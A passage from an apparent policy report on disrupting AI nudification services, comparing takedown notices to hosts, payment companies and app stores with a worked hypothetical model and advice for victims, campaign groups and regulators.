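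Other operators have changed what they do. On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues saw mentions of the most heavily promoted nudification app collapse after October 2025. The company had changed its terms so that it could end its rewards scheme and delete users' credits, which removed the incentive that kept people promoting the app. Most of the later mentions were complaints about lost credits. The app stayed open, so this wasn't a takedown, and some of its promoters moved to other apps.

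When a service disappears, its customers can also lose prepaid credits. After a Telegram bot stopped working in October 2025, one Reddit user was upset about unused credits and asked whether the bot would come back, as another service used to do. Someone replied with a referral link to an alternative. A temporary closure may not discourage customers who have learned to expect a return. Customers who repeatedly lose money might become more reluctant to pay in advance, though nobody appears to have measured this.

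The seizures of deepfake domains in 2026 are too recent to judge. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2026) promised in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* to watch for the same sites at other addresses. According to Greig, the district attorney would not say whether arrests or charges would follow. If the operators are still free and have copies of the videos, experience with DDoS services suggests that about half of the sites might return within days.

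The Manhattan office controls the 12 addresses, which now show an official notice, so it could count how many people still try to visit them. Vu and colleagues counted 1.8 million visits to the equivalent page in their study. If the office also published when any of the sites reappeared and how many visitors they then attracted, researchers would have their first proper measurement of whether services and their users come back in this trade.

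## Choosing where to send a notice

A charity that finds a nudification service can send a notice to the service's host, registrar, payment company or app store, but it rarely has time to pursue them all. The table compares these options on six criteria. "Not measured" means there seems to be no published figure for nudification services, and any figure after it comes from another kind of service.

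| Criterion | Host or registrar | Payment company | App store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of services reached | Cloudflare relays 58% of the websites on ISD's list; Namecheap registered 36% | Unclear; no payment company's name appears on more than 22% of the same websites, and the accounts may not be live | Not measured; the share of services that have an app is unknown |
| Evidence of compliance | Not measured; Cloudflare or its customers acted on 38% of reports about nonconsensual images it hosted | Not measured; nearly all the spam sellers' accounts closed within 30 days of a complaint | Apple removed about 60% of the listings reported in January 2026, and Google 56% |
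| Time to replace | Not measured; DDoS-for-hire services that returned after a domain seizure took a median of 19 hours | Not measured; at least five days for spam sellers, nearly five months for Civitai | Not measured |
| Customers lost | Not measured; DDoS-for-hire services lost much of their traffic with their old address | Not measured; Civitai's buyers fell by 53% | Not measured |
| Harm to lawful users | Not measured; probably small if the whole site is for undressing people | Not measured; probably the largest, because processors often refuse all sexual content | Not measured; falls on users of ordinary photo editors |
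| Legal force | California's AB 621; in the EU, a host that ignores a precise notice can lose its protection from liability | California's AB 621 | California's AB 621; limited in Britain |

App stores have the best evidence of compliance, because testers gave both companies a list of apps and counted how many were removed. Payment accounts seem to take operators the longest to replace. Hosts and registrars support the most services, but an operator can replace them quickly. No one has directly measured replacement time or customers lost, the two criteria that determine how much business an operator loses.

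American law rarely reaches suppliers. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on AI-made intimate images in May 2026 and found that only five explicitly target technology companies, either platforms that distribute images or companies that make the tools. AB 621 isn't one of the five, although it covers anyone who knowingly helps a service operate. The FTC has brought cases against payment processors for more than two decades, but those cases were for helping merchants defraud their customers, a poor fit for a service that delivers what it sells. In Britain, the Online Safety Act treats app stores only as ancillary services. ISD points out that, unlike social networks and search engines, they therefore don't have to assess the risk of illegal content.

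### One invented service

Suppose an operator runs a website and a phone app from the same rented server and gains 300 paying customers a day. Of these, 100 come through the app store and pay there, and 200 use the website, where 150 pay by card and 50 in cryptocurrency. Whenever the operator replaces a lost supplier, a charity takes 10 days to notice and report the new one, which then takes 5 days to act on the report. These numbers and the replacement times in the table are assumptions.

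The availability formula from earlier, A = (d + r) / (d + r + g), applies to a single supplier as well as to a whole service. Here d is 10, r is 5, and g is the time the operator needs to find a replacement.

| Supplier withdrawn | Days to replace (assumed) | New customers a day who need it (assumed) | Share of time the supplier is available | Customers lost per successful notice | Average customers lost per day |
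|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 2 | 300 | 15/17 = 88% | 600 | 35 |
| Card payment account | 30 | 150 | 15/45 = 33% | 4,500 | 100 |
| App listing | 15 | 100 | 15/30 = 50% | 1,500 | 50 |

Losing its host stops all of an operator's sales for two days, while losing its card account stops half of them for a month. One successful payment notice therefore stops about as many sales as seven or eight successful host notices. A payment notice is worth sending even when it will probably fail. If an app store removes 60 percent of the listings reported to it, the operator loses an average of 900 customers per listing notice. A payment notice with a one-in-five chance of success would have the same average effect.

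This ranking depends heavily on the assumption that the operator needs 30 days to open another card account. If it took five days, the service would lose about 38 customers a day to repeated payment notices, hardly more than to host notices. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a conference talk, describes intermediaries that began to specialise in processing card payments for sellers of counterfeit goods as brand owners stepped up their complaints. If nudification services can use similar companies, the 30-day estimate is too long.

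The ranking also assumes that people who can't pay by card give up. If more than half of them paid in cryptocurrency instead, the listing notice would do more damage than the payment notice. If about two-thirds did, even the host notice would do more. Although a charity can't see how many customers switch, it can check whether the checkout page makes it easy to pay in cryptocurrency.

The host row assumes that the website keeps its address. Suspending the domain name could do longer-lasting damage. If a fifth of the website's 200 daily customers followed old links and never found the new address, the operator would lose 40 customers a day until those links were updated, and the charity would not have to send another notice.

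### Whether to send notices together

Simple arithmetic doesn't support a charity notifying every supplier on the same day when the suppliers do different jobs, even though ISD expects lasting results only if providers act together.

If the invented service loses its host and its card account on the same day, the operator can rent a new server while applying for a new account. Everything works again after 30 days, the longer of the two replacement times. If the charity waits until the operator has replaced the host before getting the card account closed, the disruption lasts 2 + 30 = 32 days. The operator also loses slightly more customers with separate notices, 5,100 instead of 4,800, because in a joint withdrawal the site is down for the first two days and card customers couldn't have bought anything anyway. An operator who can only deal with one problem at a time would need 32 days in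 either case.

Notices about mirrors, backup bots and duplicate domains should go out together. If a service runs on two identical servers and the charity gets them closed a week apart, customers notice nothing because one server is always working. Closing both on the same day takes the service offline for two days.

Sending notices separately also warns the operator. After losing a host, a careful operator might open a spare card account, and a later payment notice would achieve little. Sending the payment notice first avoids most of this problem.

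*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studied the closest thing to a real test, the campaign against the harassment forum that Cloudflare dropped in September 2022. Over the following weeks, two other protection companies, the provider of one of the forum's web addresses and several of the world's largest network operators also cut it off. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October, then returned with roughly half its earlier activity and traffic. About 87 percent of its casual users had left, but half of its core members stayed. The campaigners lost interest after a few weeks, and the forum later regained its earlier level of activity, at least for a time.

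The companies in this campaign acted one after another, and each replacement accepted the forum before dropping it, so the outages lasted only while campaigners kept up the pressure. Earlier, in 2021, a registrar had given the forum 14 days to find another, and it moved without disruption. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had barred the forum by the end of 2016, with no visible effect on its activity. That is weak evidence against sending payment companies notices about a nudification service, because a commercial service needs sales, while a forum can survive on its members' enthusiasm. The forum's loss of casual users is more encouraging, since many nudification customers probably have little loyalty to any one site.

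Suppliers that are hard to replace may also be the most reluctant to withdraw. In May 2023 a Greek company announced that it would revoke the security certificates for the forum's dark-web address. It postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out that it was one of only two companies issuing such certificates. A payment company may also hesitate if it knows its customer has few alternatives.

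### When suppliers refuse the operator again

Coordination could do much more if new suppliers recognised the operator and refused it. Suppose three out of four refuse, and the operator learns this only after the usual waiting time. It would need four attempts on average, so replacing a host would take 8 days instead of 2, and replacing a card account 120 days instead of 30. In the invented service, the average loss would rise from 35 to 104 customers a day for host notices and from 100 to 133 for payment notices. Shared refusals would therefore add most where replacement is now quick. An operator could reduce the effect by applying to several companies at once.

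One company can do this alone by recognising its own former customers. In *Stress Testing the Booters (2015)*, researchers monitored the payment pages of DDoS-for-hire services for about six weeks in 2014, then began reporting the services' domains and accounts to PayPal. PayPal froze the accounts it found in breach of its terms and searched for related domains itself.

Across 23 fairly stable services, the average life of a PayPal account fell from about eight days to three, and PayPal's unavailability rose from 20 to 63 percent. Seven services closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin. Many kept opening PayPal accounts even though they lost the money in the frozen ones, which suggests that the alternatives brought in fewer customers. Two services avoided long interruptions by replacing accounts quickly, and one of them used 22 in the second period.

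The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the seven services might have closed anyway. It also relied on researchers checking the payment pages every day, and this monitoring became even more necessary when some operators began hiding the connection between their sites and their accounts. A charity that sends one payment notice and doesn't keep checking shouldn't expect similar results.

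### Lantern

The main scheme for passing identifiers between companies is Lantern, which Meta used in 2025 to share the addresses of nudification sites. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* lists 31 member companies. Three are financial institutions, which joined after a pilot that began in August 2024, according to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*.

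Lantern members shared 5,641 signals about AI-related child abuse material in 2025, up from 327 the year before. The most common kind was a link to an undressing service. Across all subjects, members reported acting on 27,646 web addresses, 31,504 accounts and 17,778 pieces of content after receiving signals. These are minimum figures, because reporting is voluntary. The Tech Coalition doesn't say how many of these actions concerned nudification, so it is unclear whether any service lost a supplier because of the shared signals.

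All 5,641 AI-related signals were web addresses shared by social media companies. An address helps a social network block links, but it does little to help a host or payment company recognise an operator who has bought a new address. Account details would be more useful for that, but members shared only 6,941 pieces of account information in 2025, less than 1 percent of all signals.

The Tech Coalition's report describes a case in which Meta shared signals from an investigation into the production and sale of child abuse material. The payments company Block used them to find 18 connected Cash App accounts, then closed the accounts, banned the users and reported them to the authorities. Sharing account details in a similar way could help payment companies find the people who collect money for nudification services through personal accounts.

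Lantern signals must concern child sexual exploitation, so a case involving only adult victims falls outside its scope. Cloudflare has joined but doesn't yet contribute regularly. Only companies can join, so a charity would have to ask a member to share evidence on its behalf.

Each member company has to find a breach of its own rules before acting on a signal. This slows refusals, but it protects lawful businesses from losing several suppliers because of one mistaken entry. The safeguard matters most for payments, where asking an applicant how it confirms consent should take much less time than opening the account.

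### What to send first

A victim should first try to get the image removed. She should save the evidence, send the platform a request under the Take It Down Act or its local equivalent, register the image's hash and ask search engines to remove the page from their results. If a watermark names the service, she can pass the name to a charity or the police instead of writing to its suppliers, since a supplier may forward her complaint to the service's operator.

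She should change course if:

- the platform hasn't removed the image after 48 hours, in which case she can complain to the regulator;
- the site exists to show such images, in which case a charity can write to its host and registrar for her;
- new pictures of her appear, not just copies, because somebody is still making them and the police may be able to identify that person;
- anyone threatens her or demands money, which she should report to the police at once.

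A campaign group can work on the service itself, in this order:

1. Identify the domains, apps and bots that seem to share an operator, and record every company named at the checkout.
2. Send the payment notices, with evidence of what the site sells. If a public authority is willing to send them, AB 621's 30-day period is more likely to apply.
3. Report the app listings, including any web domains the apps load.
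4. Ask the registrar to suspend the domains used only for undressing people, and write to the host about all the copies on the same day.
5. Keep checking, and record when each supplier withdrew and when the operator replaced it.

Each notice can be sent as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the others. The fifth step would also supply the replacement times missing from the comparison.

If the checkout switches entirely to cryptocurrency, the group should write to any company that converts card payments into cryptocurrency and put more effort into the registrar and app store. If an operator twice replaces the same kind of supplier within a few days, more notices to that kind of supplier will probably achieve little, and the group should give its records to a public authority. If an app's developer adds a filter that passes repeated tests on both iPhone and Android, the group can close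 the case. If lawful sellers of adult content complain that they have lost their accounts, the group has reason to rewrite its notices to ask about consent and not object to sexual content as such.

A regulator or prosecutor may be able to compel companies to hand over records that campaigners can't see, so it should start by identifying the operator. It can ask the payment company, registrar and host to preserve those records before anyone withdraws service. Vu and colleagues conclude from the forum case that court orders against one provider after another are unlikely to be very effective unless the authorities can arrest, restrain or deter the people running the site. Orders to suppliers should therefore name the operator and any related accounts as well as the current web address. A domain seizure alerts the operator to the investigation, so it should come last or on the same day as an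 arrest.

If the operator is beyond the authority's reach, its suppliers become the main target. In Britain, ISD raises the possibility of using the Online Safety Act's business disruption measures against companies that help these services make money, though it is unclear whether those measures apply, particularly to cryptocurrency companies. If the records show many unrelated operators using one supplier, the regulator should examine that supplier's checks on new customers before pursuing the services one by one.
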